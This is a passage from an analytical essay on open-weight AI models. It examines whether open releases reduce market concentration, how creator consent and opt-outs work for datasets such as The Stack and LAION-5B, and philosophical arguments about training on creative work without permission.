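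OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on running models, and its users are unusually willing to switch. Its data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. As Nagle told MIT Sloan, the site attracts people who are more likely to try open models, so open models probably have a smaller share of the rest of the market.

### Lower prices and new entrants

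The main argument that open models reduce concentration in income is about prices. A company can charge a high price for a model that nobody else can supply. Once the weights of a comparable model can be downloaded, any firm with enough chips can host it and compete on price.

Prices have fallen. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability drops by 71% a year. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or 66% a year. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, relays Mozilla's view that open releases account for much of the decline.

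Open models don't seem to force their rivals to cut prices, however. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 at about a tenth of what established companies charged, and those companies barely changed the posted prices of their existing models. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern throughout their data. Capability gets cheaper because new models offer more for the money and customers move to them. Many of those new models are proprietary, and the study doesn't separate the effect of open ones. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites evidence that the market share of open models rises and falls with their relative price and ability, as one would expect if they compete with proprietary models for at least some customers.

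Downloadable weights also give customers some protection against the developer of an open model. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Its customers could move to another company that hosted the same weights, which customers of a proprietary model could not do.

Hosting Kimi K3 takes at least eight servers with eight chips each, according to NeuronFeed. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $128 an hour, or about $92,000 a month. Thousands of companies could pay this, far more than could afford to train the model, but it is too much for an individual programmer or a small charity. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure and computing costs as a difficulty with open models, more than named any other.

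Open weights help new companies start. Hugging Face (2026) reports that start-ups often build on open models by default. For example, every model available on Thinking Machines' Tinker service has open weights. Björkegren notes that since 2023 the number of organisations making open models has grown faster than the number making proprietary ones. Open models therefore bring more participants into the income layer, even if most of the money goes to a few of them.

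Björkegren looked for signs that investors expect open and proprietary models to have different economic effects, using 23 open and 24 proprietary releases between late 2022 and 2025. In the fifteen trading days on either side of a release, yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for proprietary models and rose by about 0.1 for open ones. Investors may believe that different people will profit from the two kinds of model. But this is weak evidence about concentration, because the pattern could also reflect expected growth, companies borrowing to build their own systems, or other news at the time.

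### Chips, data and access to customers

Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open models will not break up the AI oligopoly, because a model is only one of the inputs a company needs and a few large firms own most of the others. Atkinson teaches business law and ethics at the University of Texas and was previously a lawyer at Ai2.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about 63% of the world's cloud computing. In early 2024, by Atkinson's figures, Nvidia, Intel and AMD had about 65%, 22% and 11% of the market for AI chips in data centres, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of 4,830. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so both can train on material that their rivals can't easily collect. Google and Microsoft can also offer their models to people who already use their products. Google has added Gemini to its office software and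 paid Samsung to install it on phones, and Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows.

Atkinson also draws on the history of open-source software. IBM spent a billion dollars on Linux to weaken Microsoft, and Google invested in Android to compete with Apple. Android is now the most widely used phone system in the world, but the market is still concentrated, with Google and Apple together supplying the systems for 99.5% of phones. Something similar could happen with AI if large companies use free models to attract customers to services they control.

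Atkinson wrote that a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, still dominated generative AI, and saw no compelling reason to expect open projects to change that. This assessment has aged badly. A year later, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have models a few months behind the leaders, and DeepSeek leads OpenRouter in requests. The point about inputs has aged better, because somebody has to pay for the chips to run a model no matter who trains it. Nvidia gains whether the model is open or proprietary, and it has become the most active large company in publishing models on Hugging Face.

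David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a similar argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). In a passage that Atkinson quotes, they write that relying on open AI in isolation "in many respects could make things worse", because policymakers and the public may expect benefits that it can't deliver while corporate power remains concentrated.

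This contains two claims. The first is that openness alone is not enough, which the evidence on income and chips supports. The second is that openness can do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise act, for instance by making a competition authority less willing to intervene. Market shares can't confirm the second claim because it depends on how officials behave. It is a reason for caution about step 2, because people could repeat the argument long after the conditions it relies on had changed, but it doesn't show that a market without open models would be less concentrated.

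### What company valuations can show

Atkinson's main numerical evidence that the large companies are winning is a table of what AI companies were worth in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and in November 2025. The four technology giants gained trillions of dollars, far more than the start-ups did. Adding up the table and calculating the index from it gives a different impression:

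| | Third quarter of 2022 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta | $4.36 trillion | $11.64 trillion |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face | $0.01 trillion | $0.99 trillion |
| Start-ups' share of the total | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Index for all the companies | About 2,970 | About 2,350 |

Concentration among these companies fell by the usual measure, which is based on shares, because the giants' share went down. Atkinson acknowledges in a footnote that the start-ups grew faster, but responds that it is easier to grow from a small base and that an extra $2 trillion is worth more than an extra $300 billion. That is a fair point about who gained the most money, but it doesn't change the fall in the giants' share.

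The valuations are poor evidence for either side because they cover whole companies, including Amazon's retail business, Microsoft's office software and Meta's advertising. Technology shares had also fallen steeply by the autumn of 2022, which makes the later gains look larger. Björkegren found some sign that shares in American technology companies did worse around open model releases, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

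The start-ups in the table also became valuable mostly by selling proprietary models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which don't release the weights of their best models, account for $960 billion of the $985 billion. Mistral and Hugging Face, which are more closely associated with open models, were worth $18.5 billion together. Some of the start-ups also depend on the giants. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

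### If the releases stop

The spread of capability depends on a small number of companies that choose to give away expensive models. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, and seven of those eight came from China. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights and others continued, the best new open models would come from American companies. The best American open model is currently 177 days behind, compared with 93 days for the best Chinese one. It was made by Amazon, one of the three largest cloud companies.

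Developers may have less reason to release weights as their models improve. In the economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a company compares the long-term value of opening its model with that of keeping it closed. The company gains more by opening the model until its quality reaches a certain level relative to a given rival. Above that level, the company keeps the model closed because each further improvement adds more value that way.

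OpenAI's history fits this pattern. It released GPT-1 openly and GPT-2 in stages, then kept GPT-3 private. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse, but Björkegren recounts that some observers noticed it became secretive when the models became commercially useful. Alibaba already sells better image models than the ones it gives away. If Moonshot or Z.ai has the same incentives, whichever developer has just caught up is the most likely to stop releasing weights.

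Safety gives developers another reason to hold back weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test the model with outside security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work. Z.ai's concern was reasonable, since Epoch AI later reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

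Governments could also prevent releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have signed a letter supporting open weights, according to NeuronFeed. Such support from some of the largest companies is what one would expect from Atkinson's history of Linux and Android. It makes a ban less likely, but it could weaken if the companies began to lose more from open models than they gained.

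After a ban or a change of policy, the models people had already downloaded would stay competitive for longer in some tasks than in others. On OpenRouter, a leading version loses half of its share of programming work in about nine weeks, while for role-play this takes seven months. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found no decline. If open releases stopped tomorrow, translators could probably keep using today's open models for years with little disadvantage, while programmers would fall behind users of proprietary models within months.

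## What consent means for creators, and what open release does to it

A model can reach millions of people even if none of the creators whose work went into it agreed. A developer who wants both to get their agreement and to publish weights or data has an extra difficulty, because nobody can recall downloaded copies if a creator later refuses.

### What counts as consent

Consent to training has four conditions. The creator knows what the developer intends to do (informed), can refuse without penalty (voluntary), agrees only to a stated use (specific), and can withdraw later (revocable).

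*FicSim* (2025), a dataset of fan fiction for testing how well programs judge the similarity of long stories, comes close to meeting all four. The researchers wrote to each author through the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, explained the project, and invited them to sign a form, ask questions or withdraw at any time. They promised not to train models on the stories and require the same promise from anyone else who wants access. Writing to every author is practical for a small collection but would be much harder for LAION-5B, with its billions of images.

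Consent is easy to confuse with credit and payment because campaigners often demand all three together. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces the slogan "consent, credit, and compensation" to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 for protecting Indigenous peoples' cultural property. A creator can have any one of the three without the others. A programmer who gives code away consents to its use without being paid, and a novelist can win damages from a developer that used a book without permission.

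Some creators also want control over what people make with models trained on their work. In a study by Kyi and colleagues, one product designer said they would be angry if a far-right group made images with a model trained on the designer's work. Someone with that worry might agree to the training and still want a say in what people do with the model.

### A public post, a software licence and old platform terms

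An artist who posted a painting online in 2015 wanted people to see it. Hardly anyone then could have expected a program to learn from it and produce competing pictures, so the post is poor evidence of consent to training. Even communities that are relaxed about copying have rules about it. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, one participant compared training on stolen pictures to "tracing", copying another fan artist's drawing without permission or credit. But fan artists accept the use of a template that someone has offered for that purpose.

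A permissive software licence is better evidence of consent because the programmer has chosen to let strangers reuse the code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) places it "between implicit and explicit consent". It acknowledges that many programmers chose their licences before recent code models existed, which is why BigCode, the project behind StarCoder, also let people opt out.

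These licences also have conditions. Hughes and colleagues report that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, because a code model can't reliably credit the programmers whose work shaped an answer. Yet under the dataset's terms, users must obey attribution clauses "when required". Atkinson points out that the dataset contains the same kinds of licence as the code in a lawsuit against GitHub, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which require credit in the form of a copyright notice. It isn't clear that programmers who made credit a condition of reuse have consented to a model that omits it.

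Platform terms are weaker evidence of consent than a licence, because the company writes them and members who reject them have to leave and lose their audience. When the art site DeviantArt launched its own image generator in 2022, work was not marked off limits to AI developers by default, and members had to tag it themselves. *Creatives Fight Back* reports that members objected to this default. Members who accepted a platform's terms in 2012 could hardly have been informed about image generators, even if the wording was broad enough to cover them.

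| | Informed about training | Voluntary | Specific | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public post from 2015 | No | Yes, for viewing | No | The artist can delete the post but not other people's copies |
| Permissive licence from 2015 | About reuse, not about training | Yes | Covers most uses, with conditions | Usually not |
| Platform terms from 2012 | No | Only by staying off the site | No | By leaving, for future use at most |
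| FicSim's form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A programmer who picks the MIT licence today knows that companies will probably train on the code, so the licence is better evidence of consent to training for new code than for old.

### What creators say they want

Kyi and colleagues interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. Almost all wanted developers to ask before training on their work. The exceptions were employees who thought their company owned what they made in working hours. All twenty wanted payment, although many of the employees said their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. Fewer wanted credit. Of those who didn't, some thought nobody would know their name, and others didn't want it connected with whatever the model might produce.

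The interviews also suggest that a single yes or no is a poor record of what people want. Several participants would let a company train on designs or code they made for work but not on their personal projects. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with training because the tools weren't yet powerful, but expected to be much more reluctant once the tools threatened future jobs. Coding agents have since improved enough that the engineer's answer may already have changed.

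People who are asked for consent aren't always free to refuse. Another software engineer said of their employer that "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Kyi and colleagues conclude that someone who would lose work by saying no may be agreeing under pressure. They recruited participants through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr, so the study is good evidence of the reasons people have but can't show how common each one is.

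Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose a way to record more detailed answers. The researchers work at Sony AI, part of a group that also owns a large record company. They point out that a single song can have several singers, a songwriter, a producer and a sampled artist, all with some claim to it, and that agreeing to training currently means agreeing to every later use of the model. Their system would also ask for permission each time someone uses the model:

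1. A rights holder records conditions, for example that teachers may use a song in lessons but advertisers may not use it at all.
2. A user asks the model for something that draws on the song and explains what it is for.
3. A software agent compares the request with the conditions.
4. The model draws on the song only if the request meets them. Without a recorded permission, the answer is no.

This would give creators some of the control over outputs that they ask for, but someone has to run the checks. A company that offers a proprietary model can run them on every request, while someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the checks, so the proposal works poorly for open models.

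Creators in larger surveys also want to be asked. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey cited by FicSim's researchers, 96% of authors opposed training on their work without explicit consent. The queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) all wanted both consent and payment. The researchers cautiously welcomed a deal in which HarperCollins let nonfiction authors opt in for several thousand dollars, split between author and publisher.

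Many professional artists also dislike the technology. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 of them and found that 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The survey had no section on consent to training. The researchers recruited people at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted, which may have attracted those with strong opinions.

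### Whether open or non-profit use changes the answer

The replication argument would be more persuasive if creators minded the use of their work less when the resulting model is free for everyone. None of these surveys covered that question. The closest evidence is about profit. *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson, 2025) summarises a survey of 459 artists. About half didn't need payment for the use of their work as training data, but they strongly opposed for-profit companies benefiting from it.

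Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed the answers of the 252 respondents who were practising artists in the United States. Their figures on fair compensation fall into four groups:

| What the artist considered fair | Artists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, but no for-profit use or no profit for anyone | 68 | 27% |
| Would donate the work, or needs no profit from it | 63 | 25% |
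| A fee, a share of revenue or a tax | 88 | 35% |
| None of the listed options, or something else | 33 | 13% |

The first group cares about who profits, but most open models would still not satisfy them. Stable Diffusion's licence allowed commercial use, so releasing the weights increased the number of businesses that could profit from the pictures. A non-profit's model, with a licence that forbids commercial use, would come much closer to what these artists want. Even the artists who would donate their work may expect a developer to ask first, since a donation is voluntary.

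Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein call another small group, of ten artists, "Open-Source Embracers". The researchers chose the name themselves, and it doesn't come from a question about open models. These ten artists opposed requiring developers to disclose their training data, which is an odd position for supporters of open source.

In early 2023, BigCode members asked 50 people about an open project through interviews and workshops. The participants included research scientists, software engineers and community managers. Most felt neutral or positive about models training on their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out, though they valued being told and having the choice. This is weak evidence that openness helps, because the participants came from groups and events that already favour open work, such as the Mozilla Festival, and nobody reports asking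 them about a proprietary model for comparison.

Some creators value open tools for their own sake. Tim Simpson, quoted by Creative Commons on AI and art, called open-source tools "immensely important" for keeping the medium available to the average person. A roundtable on creators and open models, summarised in *Mapping Risks, Actors, and Interventions in an Open Source Environment*, discussed whether it should matter if a developer is open or commercial. Participants agreed that different kinds of developer may have different responsibilities, but had little time and didn't settle what those were. A survey could test this by describing the same training to every respondent and varying only who does it and who can use the result.

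### How an opt-out works

Most developers who offer creators a choice offer an opt-out, so they use the work unless its creator objects. The Stack, BigCode's public collection of code, has one of the best-documented procedures:

1. A programmer enters a GitHub username in a search tool called *Am I in The Stack* and sees which of their repositories it contains.
2. The programmer asks for removal. At first, as Kocetkov and colleagues explain, this meant filling in a form, accepting an invitation to a private project page and posting a request there. Later it took two clicks.
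3. A program checks that the request came from the account that owns the code.
4. BigCode removes the code from the next version of the dataset, which it planned to publish about every three months.
5. People who downloaded an earlier version are supposed to replace it, because the terms of use require this.
6. The next model trains on the new version. Existing models do not change.

The last step, making a finished model "unlearn" something, is the weakest. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that methods for doing this have limited reliability, often leaving some of the information behind or damaging the model's other abilities.

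Images have a similar system. Spawning, a start-up founded by the artists Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon, built a site called Have I Been Trained, where people can search LAION-5B and mark their pictures as off limits for AI training. According to The Decoder, Spawning announced in December 2022 that Stability AI would respect these marks when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, and artists had until 3 March 2023 to add them.

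| Collection | Cut-off | Who opted out | What they opted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 31 October 2022 | 9 people | 138 repositories |
| The Stack | February 2023 | 44 people | Number of repositories not given |
| The Stack v2 | 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories (22,066 files) |
| LAION-5B, through Spawning | 3 March 2023 | Individuals, platforms and companies | About 80 million images |

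The first nine people to opt out of BigCode's dataset had to do so within four days of its introduction, two weeks before the search tool came out. They owned 299 repositories, but *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that 161 of these were already excluded because they had no permissive licence. A year later, opt-outs still removed few files. BigCode's malware scan removed more than two and a half times as many, according to the figures in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*.

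These low numbers could mean that few programmers object, which would fit the 50 consultations, or that few heard about the opt-out, which BigCode announced on X. Not opting out is evidence of consent only if programmers knew they could. Some of those who did opt out wrote that BigCode should have asked first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Others worried about legal liability, or thought their code was too bad to learn from.

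Spawning's much larger total, 80 million works or about 1.4% of LAION-5B, is a poor measure of how many individual artists opted out. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people using the site had opted out only about 40,000 of those works, or one in every 2,000. The rest came through partnerships with platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock. One default setting on a platform can therefore affect more works than thousands of individual decisions, and a platform could also use that power to opt its members in.

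*Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* argues that opt-outs shift the burden from developers to artists, who have to learn that each scheme exists, find every copy of every picture and repeat the work for the next developer. Programmers have the same trouble with copies, because a permissive licence lets anyone put their code in another repository. BigCode's removal tool works by account, so a copy under someone else's name can stay in the dataset.

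A website owner can try to refuse all crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automatic crawlers should leave alone. It dates from 1994 and relies on the crawler's cooperation. An illustrator with a page on somebody else's site usually can't edit the file. Hutiri and colleagues cite researchers who found that CommonPool, a large public collection of images and captions, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices. Atkinson writes that sites which block OpenAI's crawler often admit Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes billions of web pages for anyone to download. A company can therefore obey robots.txt on every site and still get pages its own crawler was refused from Common Crawl.

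### What changes after release

Suppose a programmer asked BigCode in April 2023 to remove some code. That code would still have been in the training data for StarCoder, which came out the next month, because the cut-off for removals had been in February. BigCode could leave the code out of the next dataset and the next model, but people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May. Under the terms, they had to update their copies, but BigCode could hardly check that they had.

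Atkinson calls this a "one-way ratchet", because open releases can add to other developers' training material but never reduce it. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. If the owner of a proprietary model agrees to a creator's request, it can delete the work, train a replacement and switch off the old model. A developer who has published the weights can also delete the work and train a replacement, but can't stop other people from running the old model.

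Proprietary developers often don't use that power. OpenAI promised in May 2024 to let people specify whether their work could be used for training, but Atkinson notes that the feature had not appeared by January 2025. Opting out of one company's training also doesn't bind any other company. Open release therefore removes a remedy that proprietary developers could offer creators but have offered only occasionally.

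Open release also increases the number of parties an artist would have to ask. With a proprietary model, the artist can send a refusal to one company. With Stable Diffusion, the parties included LAION, Stability AI and thousands of hobbyists. Each could make a separate decision about the artist's work, and the artist might not have heard of any of them.

Timing matters more for open models because an opt-out after release comes too late for copies already in circulation. A developer who wants real consent therefore has to ask beforehand. The creator can't fully withdraw consent later, but people do sometimes make permanent gifts, such as by putting a work in the public domain. A creator can still agree to an open release if they understand that it is permanent and that strangers may use the model for almost anything. Having posted work online in the past or accepted a platform's terms doesn't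 show that they understood this.

### Hollie Mengert

In late 2022, the Los Angeles illustrator Hollie Mengert learned from an email that someone had made a model that imitated her style. Baio (2022), in *Invasive Diffusion*, interviewed her and the model's creator, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada. Kalu had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of Mengert's illustrations and published the result under an open licence. The fine-tuning took about two and a half hours on a rented chip and cost less than $2. Users typed "holliemengert artstyle" in their prompts to get the style.

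Kalu used DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image model a new subject or style from a handful of pictures. Google's researchers had announced it that August but kept the code private because of the risk of misuse. Eleven days after the announcement, an engineer at Amazon's cloud company published a working version for Stable Diffusion. Because Stable Diffusion's weights were public, Google couldn't stop others from applying the method to it, even though it could restrict its own model.

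Mengert found the model "invasive" and said she would have refused permission. She couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures, because they belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House. She also thought the model copied her brushwork and colours but not the expressive characters that got her hired. Having her name on the model bothered her most, though Kalu had used it so as not to hide her influence.

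Kalu thought the training was legal and technology like this was inevitable. When Baio asked whether an artist should have any say, Kalu hesitated and said that this case was different because "it directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". After hearing how Mengert felt, Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that Mengert had no connection with it. The model stayed online, and two days later Kalu released another, trained on 40 images by the comic-book artist James Daly III.

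This case is a literal example of the replication argument's "anyone can train." A student could make the model for $2, no large company controlled it, and anyone could use it for free. That made things worse for Mengert, because anyone else with a few of her pictures could do the same. A proprietary service can also imitate a living artist when a user types the artist's name, but its owner can block that name for all users at once.

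### What Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed

Greg Rutkowski, an artist who works on games, became famous among users of image generators because adding his name to a prompt gave popular results. He told Forbes that searching for his name turned up more AI pictures than his own paintings, which he found "terrifying" (PetaPixel, *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version*, 2022). When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, users complained that his name no longer worked, and many assumed the company had removed his pictures.

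Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said of Stable Diffusion 2 that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here". The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* explains that the company had removed sexual images from the training data, and that artists' names lost their effect because it had switched from CLIP to OpenCLIP to read prompts. Mostaque said CLIP's training data contained many artists and celebrities. OpenCLIP had much weaker associations with their names.

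The model could therefore still have learned from Rutkowski's paintings, even though typing his name no longer had much effect. The change accidentally gave him some relief from imitations but did nothing about consent. The relief was limited because people could keep using the earlier weights. Mostaque also told those who missed the artists to "fine-tune back in" whatever they wanted.

### Finding out

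Published training data lets creators find out whether someone used their work, which proprietary developers rarely make possible. An artist can search LAION-5B for a painting, and a programmer can search The Stack for a function. BigCode also released a tool that checks whether code written by its model matches anything in the training data and, if so, shows where it came from. Nobody outside OpenAI could search the unpublished data behind CLIP. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* quotes Mostaque as saying that "nobody knew what was in it".

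In Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein's sample, 81% of artists wanted developers to be required to disclose in detail the art they train on, and only 9% disagreed. Without disclosure, a creator has little idea whom to ask for payment or removal. OpenAI offered artists an opt-out around the launch of DALL-E 3 but would not tell Bloomberg Law how many people had completed it.

Many open models don't let creators check whether their work was used in training. Anyone could download Llama 2's weights, but Longpre, Mahari and colleagues list it with ChatGPT and Google's Bard among popular systems that don't disclose even basic information about their training data. Creators can look for their work only when developers publish the data, as BigCode and Ai2 do.

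Developers who are open about their data can also attract more criticism. Dryhurst told VentureBeat that LAION and Stability AI may get "disproportionate scrutiny" because they have been transparent from the beginning. If people complain mostly about developers whose data they can see, other developers have a reason to hide theirs.

A developer could make its training data searchable by publishing an index in which creators look up their own work, while keeping the files and even the weights private. BigCode already does part of this with the unfiltered collection behind The Stack. Only the project's stewards can access the collection, which they keep partly to look up licences and trace where code came from.

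## Whether wide access answers the unfairness of taking work without consent

Step 3 of the replication argument is the moral claim that data extraction is unfair because a few actors end up with the capability or the gains. We can test this by keeping the model and the unlicensed work it was trained on the same, and changing only who can use the model. If the unfairness disappears once everyone has access, concentration was the cause, but if some of it remains, step 3 is wrong or incomplete.

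Whether wide access answers the unfairness depends on why it is wrong to take someone's work without asking. There are four main explanations, and *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) develops three of them from what protesting artists say about image generators. Goetze, a philosopher, agrees with O'Brien that the models are not literally a "heist", because no artist has lost an original. Plagiarism doesn't cover the complaint either, since models only occasionally reproduce a training picture. Goetze concludes that the artists object mainly to the use of their creative labour without permission.

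### Use without permission

The simplest explanation is about respect for the person who made the work:

1. Creators have a claim over how others use their work.
2. Using it without permission, where custom doesn't already allow that use, treats the creator merely as a means to someone else's ends.
3. Developers trained on creators' work without permission, and no custom allowed it.
4. So they wronged the creators, including those who lost nothing.

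The second premise comes from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. Goetze supports the argument with an example from Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, in which secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if the copy does some good. The owner still has the notes, so the wrong can't be the loss of them. Handing out copies to the whole class afterwards wouldn't undo the wrong.

### Taking the fruits of labour

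Goetze takes a second argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who was writing mostly about farming:

1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials they are free to use owns what they make.
3. Artists make their works out of language, stories, ideas and techniques, which nobody owns.
4. So artists own their works, and a developer has no right to build a model from them without permission.

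Goetze quotes a digital artist who makes the same point with an analogy. The artist compares AI companies to bakers who, instead of buying wheat, have built robots that fly to the farmer's field and harvest it without asking. The analogy answers defenders of AI who say that anyone may bake bread and customers will buy the best.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the artist still has the picture, whereas the farmer has lost the wheat. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on AI Art*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds that copyright expires, unlike ownership of a car. Goetze responds to the first point by arguing that taking labour is wrong because the owner didn't agree to it. So the Lockean argument mainly explains why artists have a claim over their work. The argument from respect is still needed to explain why ignoring that claim is wrong when artists lose nothing.

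### An unfair division of the gains

The third explanation is the closest to step 3. Goetze bases it on John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice:

1. People should have equal shares of income, opportunity and other social goods, unless an unequal division benefits those who have least.
2. Image generators take income and opportunities from artists, many of whom already earn little, while large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft benefit.
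3. No regulation corrects this.
4. So the division is unjust.

The charge of exploitation is that the companies also gain by using the artists' own work. Goetze compares this to colonial conquest, in which a powerful party seizes a resource, claims a right to it and keeps the profits, while threatening the livelihood of the people it took the resource from.

Goetze doesn't think royalties would solve the problem. Locke allowed people to take things from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a picture leaves the original in place, but a model produces images much faster than any person and can leave artists too little paid work. Goetze calls this effect "suffocating the competition". Rawls included the social bases of self-respect among the goods a society distributes. Goetze argues that developers damage these when they repeatedly ignore artists' wishes,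 and letting artists download the model for free doesn't repair that damage.

The second premise is easier to dispute. Goetze looks at who is worst off within the creative industries, but Rawls applied the principle to society as a whole, where many of the poorest people are not artists and might benefit from free pictures. One LessWrong commenter objects that it is unfair to focus on artists because people who enjoy art outnumber them by several orders of magnitude. But Rawls's principle gives priority to the people with the least, not to the largest total benefit, so the answer depends on whether a given model helps or harms those people.

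### Enclosure of a commons

In England, landowners once fenced off fields and pastures that villagers had shared, which was called enclosure. Some people see proprietary models as a modern version of it. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) describes a digital commons of wikis, public code, openly licensed pictures and discussion sites such as Reddit, along with the infrastructure that supports them. Software Heritage's *Statement on Large Language Models for Code* (2023) also calls public source code a commons that "embodies decades of human creative effort".

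The argument runs:

1. Many people built the commons and keep it going for general use.
2. Much of a model's value comes from it.
3. A company that keeps the model private turns this shared value into private income and returns little.
4. So it wrongs everyone who shares the commons, including people whose own work it never used.

Huang and Siddarth are less firm about this conclusion. They leave open how far using public data obliges a company to pay the people who made it.

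Enclosure is an imperfect comparison, since training a model on Wikipedia doesn't remove Wikipedia. But models can damage the commons in other ways. Huang and Siddarth warn that people may ask a model instead of visiting the sites it learned from, and then contribute less to those sites. Artists may stop posting work for fear that a machine will replace them, and generated text of doubtful quality may fill the web. Open Future's *We need frameworks that balance sharing and consent* (2023) also warns of a "cooling effect on contributions". An open model can have all these effects, and may have them on a larger scale because more people can run it and nobody can withdraw it.

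### The objection that human artists also learn from others

The objection Goetze takes most seriously is that all artists study other people's pictures, usually without asking. If using a work without permission is theft, much of human art seems to be theft too. If it isn't theft, it is hard to see why training a model should be.

Goetze first replies that artists who share work customarily expect other people to learn from it, and generally welcome this, but had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the billion. In the same way, someone may tell friends about a new job on Facebook without agreeing to let advertisers use the information. Sandberg points out in *Reflective Equilibrium in a Turbulent Lake* that cartoonists, designers and other groups have each developed their own rules about copying and tracing, and that image models affect all of these groups at once,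 regardless of their rules.

This reply is limited because customs can change. A community could come to accept training on its work, or accept it only for models that everyone can use. Openness would then matter because the community had made it a condition. Without such a custom, a developer can't assume that publishing the weights makes up for not asking creators.

The second reply is about scale. *Some Thoughts on AI Art* lists several differences between people and models:

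- A person can see only a limited number of pictures and produce a limited number, while a model can learn from a large share of all published images and then supply a whole market.
- A person can form rich general ideas from a few examples, while a model needs a huge number, so what it learns from each may be shallower and closer to copying.
- A person can understand what plagiarism is and try to avoid it, while most models of the time had no safeguard against it.

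The last two differences may shrink as models improve, but the difference in scale won't. Releasing the weights increases it, because thousands of people can then run the same model.

Philosophers have also looked for a right that would cover training but not human learning. James McIntyre proposed two arguments for one in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026), a commentary in the same journal, summarises and criticises them. The first argument is that creators have a strong right over their work, similar to a patent. Such a right would normally stop people from learning from the work too, but their freedom of thought outweighs the right. A model has no freedom of thought to protect, so the right still applies to training. McIntyre ultimately doubts that creators have such a strong right.

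The second argument compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery owner may ban photography and still let visitors look, so a website owner may block crawlers that collect training data and still admit human readers. Bozenhard objects that this protects the site's owner, who often isn't the artist. Meta has trained its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users had no practical way to refuse. Most artists can't negotiate with a platform, though a famous one might.

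Bozenhard suggests a different basis for restricting training, called inspirational responsibility. People can give reasons for how they use earlier work, and can be praised or blamed for it. James Joyce deserves credit for what *Ulysses* does with Homer's *Odyssey*, and a plagiarist deserves blame. A model is not a person, so it can't be responsible in this way. Bozenhard argues that creative life depends on such responsibility, and that this could justify restrictions.

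This explains why people tolerate borrowing by artists, but it is less clear that it makes training wrong. The people who choose a model's training data can answer for that choice, just as a photographer can answer for a photograph even though the camera can't. Bozenhard considers this reply and suggests that responsibility might then be spread among too many people. If so, open release makes the problem worse, because more people help shape the model.

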